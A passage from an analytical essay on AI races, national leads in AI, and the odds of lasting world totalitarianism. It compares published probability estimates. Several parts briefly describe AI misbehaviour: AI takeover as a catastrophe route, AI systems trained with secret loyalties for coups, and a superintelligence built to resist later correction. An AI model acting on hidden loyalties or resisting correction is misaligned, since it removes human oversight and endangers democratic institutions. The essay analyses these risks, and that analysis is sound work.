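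The figure depends heavily on the date chosen. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The figure also depends on which country's open models are counted. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China was about three months ahead of the United States in open models.

Other estimates range from about four months to most of a year. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on general ability from January 2026 to the spring. In Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from a study by Mozilla. The gap is wider in hacking, which has more direct military uses. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 about where the closed leaders stood in the spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026),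 in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores as 160 for GLM-5.3 and 171 for the two leading closed models, and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Tests with public questions may understate how far behind the trailing models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or not, which raises scores more than it improves the skill being tested.

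American efforts to stop copying have not yet stopped China's progress. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a campaign by American security agencies and AI companies against distillation, or training on a rival's outputs. Chinese companies released little of note for two months, and some observers concluded that they had depended on copying. Then, in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and scored 55 on another widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. One release can't settle how much Chinese companies owe to distillation, but it suggests that blocking distillation isn't enough to hold them back for long.

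### What a six-month lead is worth

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the "time horizon" of a model. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A lead of six months therefore multiplies the length of task by:

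$$2^{6/3.6}\approx 3.2$$

The best public models can now complete tasks of about 27 hours half the time. If the leader's models could do the same, a rival six months behind could complete tasks of about eight and a half hours at that success rate. By the same calculation, Kimi's 93-day lag amounts to a factor of 1.8 in task length.

The arithmetic behind the threefold figure is fairly robust, though the horizons themselves are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that no variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error of that size would change 3.2 to between 2.9 and 3.6.

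The practical effect of a threefold difference in task length is harder to judge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Real work may also be much messier than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based estimates with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A rival whose models can only do tasks a third as long could also produce more than a third as much by using more chips, more attempts or more human help.

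On the present trend, a six-month lead keeps the leader's horizons about three times as long as the follower's. If progress sped up so that horizons doubled every 1.8 months, the same lead would make them ten times as long. This is Davidson's growth argument applied to AI ability instead of economic output.

There are signs that progress is speeding up in this way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation, which found that AI at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to fully automate this research much sooner than he used to, but thinks an intelligence explosion is only moderately more likely. Extra AI labour had roughly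 doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments, though he thinks one could still come later.

The acceleration is clear only if one includes models that Anthropic has not released. That makes every public estimate of the gap between countries unreliable, as Raschka recognises. If American companies used their best models privately for six months while Chinese companies released theirs at once, the true American lead would be six months longer than it looked. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, so the lead could be shorter.

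Outsiders are unlikely to learn the answer from the companies. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So at least one leading company is already trying to limit the spread of such information for its own reasons, without any government plan to outgrow the world. The better such efforts work, the less a rival government can know about how far behind it is.

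## Whether the leading state would impose a world dictatorship

A state far enough ahead in AI to dominate all the others would still have to choose to do so. Even if it gave orders to every foreign government, it might not want to control how foreigners live. The argument that an AI lead would result in global totalitarianism depends on the state choosing both domination and control, and people who write about AI races often take one of these choices for granted.

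### Winning and winning cheaply

In the IAPS article, Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A state with a decisive advantage is almost certain to get what it wants from any opponent but may suffer heavy losses in the process, whereas a state with an overwhelming advantage would suffer almost none.

His example is the United States disempowering China. A confrontation would divert resources from an explosively growing American economy and end profitable trade. It would also put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons still worked.

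Aschenbrenner expects the leading state's advantage to be overwhelming. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his prediction that the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". If so, the prospect of losses would hardly restrain the leader. If the advantage is only decisive, the leader has good reasons to bargain.

Delaney's costs are mostly those of winning, and ruling afterwards costs extra. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgents suggests at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents. For the roughly 7.9 billion people who live outside the United States, that comes to:

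$$7.9\text{ billion}\times\frac{20}{1000}\approx 158\text{ million}$$

Policing the world to a totalitarian standard would take nearly the whole American labour force. Empires have usually avoided this problem by getting local people to do the work. Britain governed some 300 million Indians with little more than a thousand senior civil servants, because Indian soldiers, clerks and princes did most of the governing. But an empire run that way has to leave much of daily life alone, which a totalitarian one can't do. So a totalitarian world dictatorship probably needs machines that can do the policing, a much stronger requirement than machines that can win a war.

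### Four forms of domination

A dominant state could annex other countries, install client governments in them, use compellence to get its way on particular matters, or just forbid them to build advanced AI. These differ a great deal in which outside pressures they remove:

| Form of domination | Foreign competition | Emigration | Example of freer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annexing every country | Ends | Ends | Ends if the regime rules all its territory in the same way |
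| Client governments everywhere | Ends while the clients stay loyal | Ends if the clients close their borders or send people back | Ends only if the clients are about as repressive |
| Compellence | Ends on matters the leader cares about | Ends if other governments agree to send people back | Mostly survives |
| A ban on rival AI | The military threat ends, but ordinary trade rivalry survives | Survives | Survives |

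Even annexation doesn't automatically remove the example of freer people. After China took back Hong Kong in 1997, the city kept a free press for more than twenty years and held an annual vigil for the people the army had killed around Tiananmen Square. Visitors from the mainland could buy banned books there. Beijing ended most of this only in 2020, with a national security law.

Client governments are cheaper than direct rule but less reliable. Yugoslavia's Communists broke with Stalin in 1948. When Czechoslovakia's Communist government began to lift censorship in 1968, the Soviet Union invaded, partly for fear that the reforms would spread to its own republics. In 1989 Hungary, still a Soviet client, let East Germans cross its border into Austria.

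Finland's position during the Cold War shows what compellence can and can't do. The Finns kept their elections and market economy, but their governments avoided offending Moscow and usually sent back Soviet citizens who slipped across the border. This largely kept Finland from being a military threat to the Soviet Union or an escape route from it. But Finland was still an example of a democratic market economy, which people in Soviet Estonia could see on Finnish television.

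A stronger state might also use compellence to suppress the example that other countries set for its subjects. After a Norwegian committee gave the Nobel Peace Prize to the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2010, China froze relations with Norway for six years, until Norway promised not to undermine China's "core interests". A state with a decisive advantage could make such demands of everybody. But stopping foreigners from living visibly better than a regime's subjects would be harder than stopping them from criticising the regime.

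A ban on rival AI looks like the mildest of the four, and people who expect a decisive advantage discuss it the most. According to *The three main doctrines*, the leading state could stop all other AI programmes by threats or by force and so make its position permanent. This might be enough for a totalitarian regime. Caplan thought that a hermit state fails because its neighbours eventually become strong enough to remove it. Neighbours barred from building advanced AI would never become that strong, so the regime could close its own borders and stagnate safely beside countries that still held elections and published what they liked.

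That would be permanent totalitarianism without a world dictatorship. It would solve only part of Caplan's dilemma, because future leaders could still see that life was better abroad. A regime that feared this enough would have a reason to impose a world dictatorship.

Enforcing a ban can also lead to wider intervention. In 1991 the UN Security Council forbade Iraq to have chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Enforcing this took inspectors, sanctions and air strikes, and in 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had. A ban on advanced AI would need monitoring in every country with data centres, and whoever did the monitoring would always have an excuse to demand more.

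### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to make the Soviet Union disarm, or even withdraw from Eastern Europe.

Some people urged the United States to use its lead in atomic weapons to impose a world government. Bertrand Russell argued in October 1945 that it should form a confederation with a monopoly of atomic weapons, invite the Soviet Union to join, and go to war if the Soviets kept refusing. He hoped the threat would be enough, but by May 1948 he no longer thought so. In a letter to an American correspondent, he said he expected the West to lose most of Europe for a time in such a war, and wrote that it would be worth fighting "even at such a price". He later denied having held these views, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

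Russell opposed dictatorship. He wanted a world government because he thought a war in which both sides had the bomb would be a catastrophe, so his humane values led him to support coercion. A leader who sincerely believed that a rival's superintelligence would escape human control could reason the same way.

Limited power explains much of why the American government did not do as Russell wished. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. A team of 39 men needed two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

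The burden of occupying Russia also mattered, because no president could easily have asked American soldiers to do it. The American armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of victory, and soldiers overseas demonstrated to be sent home sooner.

Some evidence suggests that values also restrained the United States. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military not to drop a third bomb without his permission. He told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its bombs to an international authority, though on terms that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. The strategy paper NSC-68 (1950) rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union as repugnant to many Americans, but it also judged that an attack would not make Moscow give in.

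Since all three reasons pointed the same way, we can't tell from the monopoly whether values alone would have been enough. The countries each side occupied in 1945 are a better test, because the victors could do much as they liked there. Stalin told a Yugoslav visitor that April that "everyone imposes his own system as far as his army can reach." By 1949 the Soviet Union had set up one-party states in most of Eastern Europe, while the United States had elected governments running West Germany. The United States gave Japan back its independence in 1952.

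This is fairly strong evidence that it matters who leads. But the Americans also had a rival next door to each zone, which gave them a reason to make their own rule attractive. A democracy that treats its own citizens decently may still treat foreigners badly. The Americans also occupied South Korea, where they left behind an increasingly authoritarian president, and they helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

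### American primacy after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal. A Pentagon strategy draft that leaked in March 1992 made preventing the rise of a new rival its first aim. Officials rewrote it after an outcry, and the United States then did nearly the opposite by trading with China and supporting its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. At market exchange rates, China's economy grew from about 6% of the size of the American economy in 1991 to about three-quarters in 2021.

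The United States showed less restraint toward weaker countries. By Monteiro's count, it was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. It invaded Iraq in 2003, but not North Korea, which was about to acquire nuclear weapons and could already shell Seoul. Libya's Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme that year, and in 2011 American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. These cases suggest that when an American government strongly disliked a regime, much of its restraint came from the regime's power and the losses it expected from a war.

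For more than a century the United States could easily have conquered Canada or Mexico, but it did not, which is some evidence that a leading state would not impose a world dictatorship. Perhaps it had little to gain, since it could buy what they produced. The norm against annexation is also not fixed. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to get Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally.

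Advanced AI would weaken the restraints of power and cost. It might find the missiles that deterred attacks in the past, and machines could replace the soldiers whose deaths turned voters against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. AI could also weaken the restraint of values. The values that restrained the United States included those of generals, members of Congress, conscripts and taxpayers, as well as presidents. All of them had to go along with a war, and some would have refused. If AI systems fight the war and also produce the wealth that pays for it, far fewer people have to agree. The leader's own values then matter much more, and neither precedent shows that they would be enough to restrain the state.

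### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei wants to prevent an AI-powered dictatorship by making sure that democracies win. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported it. This would isolate the most hostile governments, which would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain. He hoped this strategy would lead to the "eternal 1991".

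The dominance the United States gained in 1991 did not last. Russia drifted back into autocracy and China caught up, in part because the United States left both to run their own affairs. To make such dominance last, a coalition of democracies would have to either keep its technological lead permanently or change how its rivals are governed.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* came out on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and that it is unclear whether our institutions are mature enough for it. He still wanted democracies to be strong, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he now thought they should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He favoured using it to "disrupt and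 degrade autocracies from the inside". He was more worried about autonomous weapons, The Decoder reports, mainly because they could leave too few "fingers on the button".

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements. That seems right about the goal, but the emphasis did change, since a government in which too few people control powerful AI might well be an elected one. In a later post, written after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how good AI was getting at hacking, Amodei called AI models tools of "global and national strategic consequence" and urged policymakers to act.

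Aschenbrenner also wants the United States and its allies to win, but he proposes that America offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that it would win decisively. They would agree not to build their own superintelligence, and in return they would get a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in their affairs.

In the table's terms, this is a ban on rival AI and little else. China's government would survive and keep control of a sixth of humanity. Amodei's strategy would go further and use AI to weaken autocracies from within. So an autocratic government that believes the guarantee has more reason to sabotage Amodei's coalition than Aschenbrenner's. But it may well not believe it, since nobody could enforce a promise on a state with a decisive advantage.

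Both proposals assume that an autocratic leader would be worse for the rest of the world. Stalin's record in Eastern Europe supports this. China's present government is harder to judge. It does business with both democracies and dictatorships and doesn't ask them to copy its institutions, but it has never had the power to make them do so. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. They add that if a race did start, the United States would not be guaranteed to win.

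Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, rejects the entente strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and says that some of its supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so neither side would win the race. If he is right, the character of the leading government hardly matters.

### Whether a democracy would stay one

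Michael Dickens makes a different argument against the entente case in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (EA Forum, 6 April 2026). He argues that even if superintelligence does what its controllers want, the result would be a de facto global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built it first.

He argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much harm. He imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the project's head decides to seize power. The president could send the army, but the superintelligence would defeat it. Congress could order the agency to hand over control, but the agency could refuse. Democracy would then exist only "by the grace of whoever controls" the system.

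Dickens sees two ways out. The first is for progress to be slow enough, and access to AI wide enough, that no new generation of AI could overpower all the copies of the previous one. He doubts that anyone would arrange this, because the best models need ever more expensive hardware and companies gain by keeping them to themselves. In a follow-up that August in his newsletter, *Philosophical Multicore*, he gave such a gradual plan perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of working. The second is a superintelligence that protects civil liberties and refuses orders to violate them. It would have to resist later changes to that rule, so a mistake in the rule could be impossible to correct.

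The phrase "de facto" is the weak point. A ruler who could override everyone but leaves courts, newspapers and private life alone is not running a totalitarian regime, and arguably not a dictatorship either. Dickens has shown that freedom would become insecure, not that it would end. That insecurity is still serious, because freedom would last only if every later holder of the same power declined to use it, and any one who did use it could end freedom permanently.

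One reader who replied on the EA Forum thought a messy, contested outcome was more likely than a world dictatorship, with dozens of serious AI developers in rival countries. The reader pointed out that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not turn it into stable government. People had also expected nuclear weapons to lead to a world dictatorship, but the world that followed was dangerous without being totalitarian. The reader added that members of an organisation that tries to seize power often defect, leak or sabotage the plan.

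A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay noted that Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, did not take over the United States. The commenter expected the government to step in before any AI project could defy it, and most developers to hand over control willingly. When Anthropic's models became very good at finding security flaws, the company set up a project to fix the flaws rather than use them to steal money.

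The developers' conduct so far supports that last point, as does the way Anthropic and OpenAI took their codebreaking discoveries to the government in December. But if every developer defers to the state, the problem remains, because whoever runs the state gets the superintelligence.

The historical analogies are weaker than they look. Oppenheimer could not have used a bomb without aircrews who took orders from somebody else, and a bomb cannot arrest people, read their letters or collect taxes. AI might do all of these. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the Americans lacked reliable local officials and lost patience with the cost, and AI could change both. The point about defectors is much stronger, at least until AI systems replace the people who might defect. Another reader's point that a dictatorship built on AI need not be global is also much stronger, because the essay mostly shows how a government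 could lose control at home and says little about why the new ruler would want to rule the rest of the world.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is much more hopeful. It argues that writers who predict permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutions that have helped liberal societies survive despite similar predictions in the past. But the summary of a Forethought podcast episode with the same title lists loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers as one reason AI could make autocracy more competitive. Past liberal societies never faced that problem, so their survival is only modest evidence that future ones would cope with it.

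A leading democracy could also fall to a deliberate plot. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that plotters have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. A head of government could replace those people with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could train secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a handful of people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50%, and said that political institutions have no serious strategy for it. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that racing to build superintelligence would itself endanger liberal democracy. Such a coup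 would be a problem for the rest of the world because it would suddenly remove a country's restraint while leaving its lead in AI intact. Plotters who had just ended free elections at home would also have more reason than the government they replaced to fear the example of free countries.

### Evidence that would separate these positions

Some evidence about what restrains powerful states should appear well before any state has a decisive advantage. If they have held back mainly to avoid losing soldiers, they should use force against weak states more often as autonomous weapons replace troops. The rate should change little if the restraint came mainly from their values, at least among democracies. Drones already allow a rough comparison, though a country may have bought them because it already planned to fight.

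The terms on which the United States sells chips and AI models abroad are also informative. Aschenbrenner's deal implies that the United States should ask buyers for little beyond guarantees that the technology won't reach a rival. Under Amodei's plan, it would reward support for democracy. Demands for territory, tribute or silence about US conduct would be a bad sign for both proposals.

Dickens and his critics disagree mainly about whether anybody could stop the people who control the strongest system. That depends partly on how far the leading developer is ahead of the next one and how many people have to approve the use of an unreleased model. The best test would be a court or legislature ordering a government to stop using its best AI for something the government badly wanted to do. If the government obeyed despite having a large lead, Dickens's "strong default" would seem overstated.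 If it refused and faced no consequences, that would cast serious doubt on the entente case, even with a democracy in the lead.

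## How likely a lasting world dictatorship is

Few people have published a probability for lasting totalitarian rule, and each estimated a different event. Some estimates cover a century and others a thousand years, and the largest are for events other than lasting dictatorship.

### Caplan's 5% over a thousand years

At the end of his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also says how this figure would change under four conditions:

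| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| None | 5% |
| The same screening exists, but parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 250, so nearly all of the risk he sees comes from countries merging. His figures also put a ceiling on how likely he can think a single world state is. Call that probability $q$, and suppose that every other future carries a risk of at least 0.1%. Then:

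$$0.25q+0.001(1-q)\le 0.05$$

This makes $q$ at most about 20%, which is fairly low for a thousand years. And Caplan thinks that even if there were only one country, it would probably not become a lasting tyranny.

He expects any merging of countries to be gradual and peaceful. He points to the European Union, which he thought had moved perhaps halfway to regional government. Other regions might copy it, and the resulting blocs might eventually join together, especially if people came to believe environmental and other dangers were too big for separate countries to handle. Since he wrote this in 2008, Britain has left the European Union and the United Nations has gained a member, South Sudan. Events so far have gone against his prediction, though eighteen years is very little evidence about the next thousand.

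None of this involves one state winning an AI race, a route to world government that Caplan dismissed in a footnote. Anyone who takes that route more seriously should presumably put the probability above 5%, or at least expect the danger sooner.

Caplan made only modest claims for his estimate. He gave a probability because calling two risks "serious" doesn't show which is greater. In an August 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario and that readers who feared for their own future were taking him too seriously.

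### 80,000 Hours and the hundredfold revision

An early version of the 80,000 Hours profile called the risk "much lower" than Caplan's 5%, on the grounds that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's estimate was for a regime that lasts a thousand years, so part of the disagreement was about how long a regime must last to count.

Stephen Clare then wrote a longer version in 2024. In the newsletter that announced it, 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, he put the chance at "much less than 1%". David Althaus, who has written about malevolent leaders, reported that Clare's article gave about 1 in 30,000. The current 80,000 Hours profile has a much higher figure, for roughly the next century:

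- There is a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible to entrench a regime.
- There is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use the technology for this.
- There is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and successfully entrench their rule.

$$0.25\times0.25\times0.05\approx0.003$$

That is 0.3%, about a hundred times the figure Althaus reported. According to the EA Forum copy of 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, the organisation updated the article after feedback, which probably explains the change. An estimate that can rise a hundredfold after feedback is not based on much evidence. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this and invites readers to put in their own numbers.

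The second factor looks too low. If the technology existed for much of a century in a world where about half the countries are autocracies, someone would very likely try to use it. Raising that factor to 95% brings the total to 1.2%. However, many of the extra attempts would come from weak rulers with little chance of success, so the third factor should fall somewhat.

The third factor has a different problem. It combines the chance of winning with the chance of staying in power. A 5% chance could mean that half of all attempts win and a tenth of the winners entrench themselves, or that a tenth win and half of those entrench themselves. The difference matters to people trying to reduce the risk, because the main obstacle is keeping power in the first case and getting ahead of everyone else in the second.

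It is also unclear whether the 0.3% includes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country but never gains the decisive advantage over rivals that the third factor seems to require.

Althaus thinks a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. But he thinks there is perhaps a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial part of it and cause vast suffering indefinitely. Clare argued that other countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replies that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. He guesses that autocracies produce 20% to 25% of world output today, and says a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future. That share is not a probability, and Althaus says he hasn't thought much about his estimate.

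The gap between Caplan and 80,000 Hours is smaller than it looks. Spreading Caplan's 5% evenly over ten centuries gives about 0.5% per century:

$$1-0.95^{1/10}\approx0.005$$

The difference shrinks from sixteenfold to less than twofold. But in 2008 Caplan thought world government was hardly a realistic threat, though it might emerge over a few centuries, so he would presumably assign this century less than an even share of the risk. 80,000 Hours expects AI to bring the danger much sooner.

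A newer 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration* (Rose Hadshar, 2025), gives no number. It calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning", and 80,000 Hours now ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. Extreme power concentration is broader than totalitarianism, because it includes any future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Hadshar allows that these people might be benevolent, or might see no need for repression once nobody could threaten them. So the higher ranking doesn't mean 80,000 Hours now thinks lasting totalitarianism is likely.

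### The chance that one state wins

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives probabilities for how the contest over superintelligence will end. The estimate starts with what the leading AI project tries to do, and then asks whether the attempt avoids an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future:

| Outcome | Chance that the leading project attempts it | Chance that the attempt avoids catastrophe | Product |
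|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 58% is the chance of catastrophe, mostly through AI systems taking over. In this estimate, attempts at a unipolar outcome fail more often because the projects rush and neglect safety, and because of the potential for misuse. If humanity avoids catastrophe, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 40%.

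The 17% covers any future in which one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the course of history. That nation could be a democracy, so the 17% is not the probability of a dictatorship. The essay warns that such a concentration of power is more likely to decay into stable authoritarianism, but it does not estimate how much more likely.

The essay's categories also differ from the ones used here. It classes an outcome as multipolar if a state gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up, even though the world was unipolar until then. Delaney's 25%, in the IAPS article, concerns a different question, whether threats of sabotage would stop a bid for dominance.

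International relations experts seem less inclined to expect one state to pull ahead, at least in the near term. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed 447 people from 72 countries in November and December 2025. According to Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026), most of them thought the United States would no longer be the world's dominant power by 2036. This is weak evidence against a decisive American lead, because being the dominant power in the ordinary sense requires far less than a decisive lead, and the survey came before a year of very fast AI progress.

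### What newer surveys measure

The most relevant recent survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June of how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian. Two of them, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian, and the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. But if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

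These are high numbers for countries such as Germany, Japan and the United States. They support the idea that a country could take the lead as a democracy and later become a dictatorship. But "authoritarian" here is a category in a general index of democracy and falls far short of totalitarian. A country that was authoritarian in 2040 could also be free again by 2060.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, also lists the concentration of power among the five AI risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that time. The researchers told MIT Sloan that these probabilities shouldn't be added together because the categories overlap. Five years is far too short to show whether a regime would last.

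### Fitting the estimates to the chain

The five links in the argument give a common frame for these figures. A state gains a lead, the lead becomes decisive, the state is or becomes totalitarian, it uses its advantage to end the outside pressures, and the regime lasts. Each estimate covers a different part of this:

| Source | Event | Period | Probability | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
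| Caplan, in Bostrom and Cirkovic | A totalitarian world government emerges and lasts a thousand years | Emerges within 1,000 years | 5% | The end result, mostly by a route without conquest |
| 80,000 Hours | Someone gains a decisive advantage and entrenches a totalitarian regime | About a century | 0.3% | All five links, in three factors |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime keeps a non-trivial share of the future | None given | Perhaps over 1% | The third and fifth, without world rule |
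| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | One state gains a decisive advantage and uses it to shape the future | Roughly this century | 17% | The first two and part of the fourth |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least two more large democracies become authoritarian | By 2040, if AI progress is rapid | 25% | Part of the third |

Figures from different rows can't simply be multiplied together, because they may describe different situations. For example, multiplying the 17% chance of a unipolar outcome by Caplan's 25% for a world with one country gives about 4%, but Caplan's figure is for a world government that probably began by consent and then had up to a thousand years to go bad. A state that dominates the others by threats hasn't reduced the number of countries, and if it is already a dictatorship when it wins, its chance of becoming a lasting tyranny might be much higher than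 25%.

A proper calculation needs conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier links have held. A lead of some size already exists, so four factors remain:

$$P(\text{decisive})\times P(\text{totalitarian}\mid\text{decisive})\times P(\text{ends pressures}\mid\text{both})\times P(\text{lasts}\mid\text{all three})$$

The conditions matter because the links affect one another. A totalitarian government might be more likely than a democracy to use a decisive advantage against free countries. If so, multiplying the chance that the winner is totalitarian by the average chance that a government would use its advantage this way would give too low an estimate.

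### A worked comparison

No published estimate compares a world regime with national regimes, so none shows how much a unipolar outcome adds to the danger. The following numbers are invented to make that comparison. "Lasting" means surviving for a thousand years, and the example leaves out the possibility of an AI takeover.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a unipolar outcome, and a 10% chance that such an outcome becomes lasting totalitarianism. The 10% might come from a 40% chance that the state is totalitarian, a 50% chance that it ends the outside pressures, and a 50% chance that it then lasts. The overall probability is:

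$$0.2\times0.1=0.02$$

There is a 2% chance of a lasting world regime. Because it would rule everyone, the expected share of humanity living under it is also 2%.

In the other 80% of cases, suppose there are ten totalitarian regimes, each ruling 2% of humanity and each with an independent 5% chance of lasting. The chance that this happens and at least one regime lasts is:

$$0.8\times(1-0.95^{10})\approx0.32$$

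The expected share of humanity under these regimes is much smaller:

$$0.8\times10\times0.02\times0.05=0.008$$

In this example, a lasting totalitarian regime is therefore 16 times as likely to be national as global. But the expected share of humanity living under a lasting world regime is 2%, compared with 0.8% for lasting national regimes. When national regimes last, there is usually just one, with about as many people as Bangladesh.

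Preventing a unipolar outcome might therefore do little to prevent lasting totalitarianism somewhere, but greatly reduce the number of people trapped under it. Unlike the subjects of a world regime, those people would also have outsiders who could take in refugees, bargain over the treatment of prisoners, and be ready to act if the regime turned out to be weaker than it looked.

### How easily the ranking flips

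These conclusions depend heavily on the probability that a national regime lasts. The next table varies only that probability, and its final column gives the constant yearly risk of falling that would produce each value.

| Chance that each national regime lasts | Chance that at least one does | Expected share of humanity under national regimes | Yearly risk of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.08% | 0.53% |
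| 5% | 32% | 0.8% | 0.30% |
| 15% | 64% | 2.4% | 0.19% |

With a 15% chance, national regimes trap more people in expectation than the world regime does. Below 12.5%, the world regime traps more. Someone who agrees with Caplan that totalitarian rule can't survive free neighbours would choose the top row's figure or a lower one, which makes the world regime responsible for nearly all of the expected harm. Someone who thinks one well-defended country is enough to sustain totalitarian rule might choose the bottom row, and would have much less reason to treat a unipolar outcome as the main danger.

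The yearly risks in the last column differ very little. In the middle row, a regime falls about once in 330 years, and in the bottom row about once in 530. The historical record is far too short to show which is right.

All three yearly risks are also well below any rate in the data of Geddes and colleagues, where even monarchies fell at about 2% a year. At that rate, a regime's chance of lasting a thousand years is about two in a billion. So unless AI changes how dictatorships decay, both sides of the comparison are close to zero. Every estimate that gives lasting totalitarianism more than a tiny chance assumes that new technology or a world without rivals will make regimes far more durable than they have ever been.

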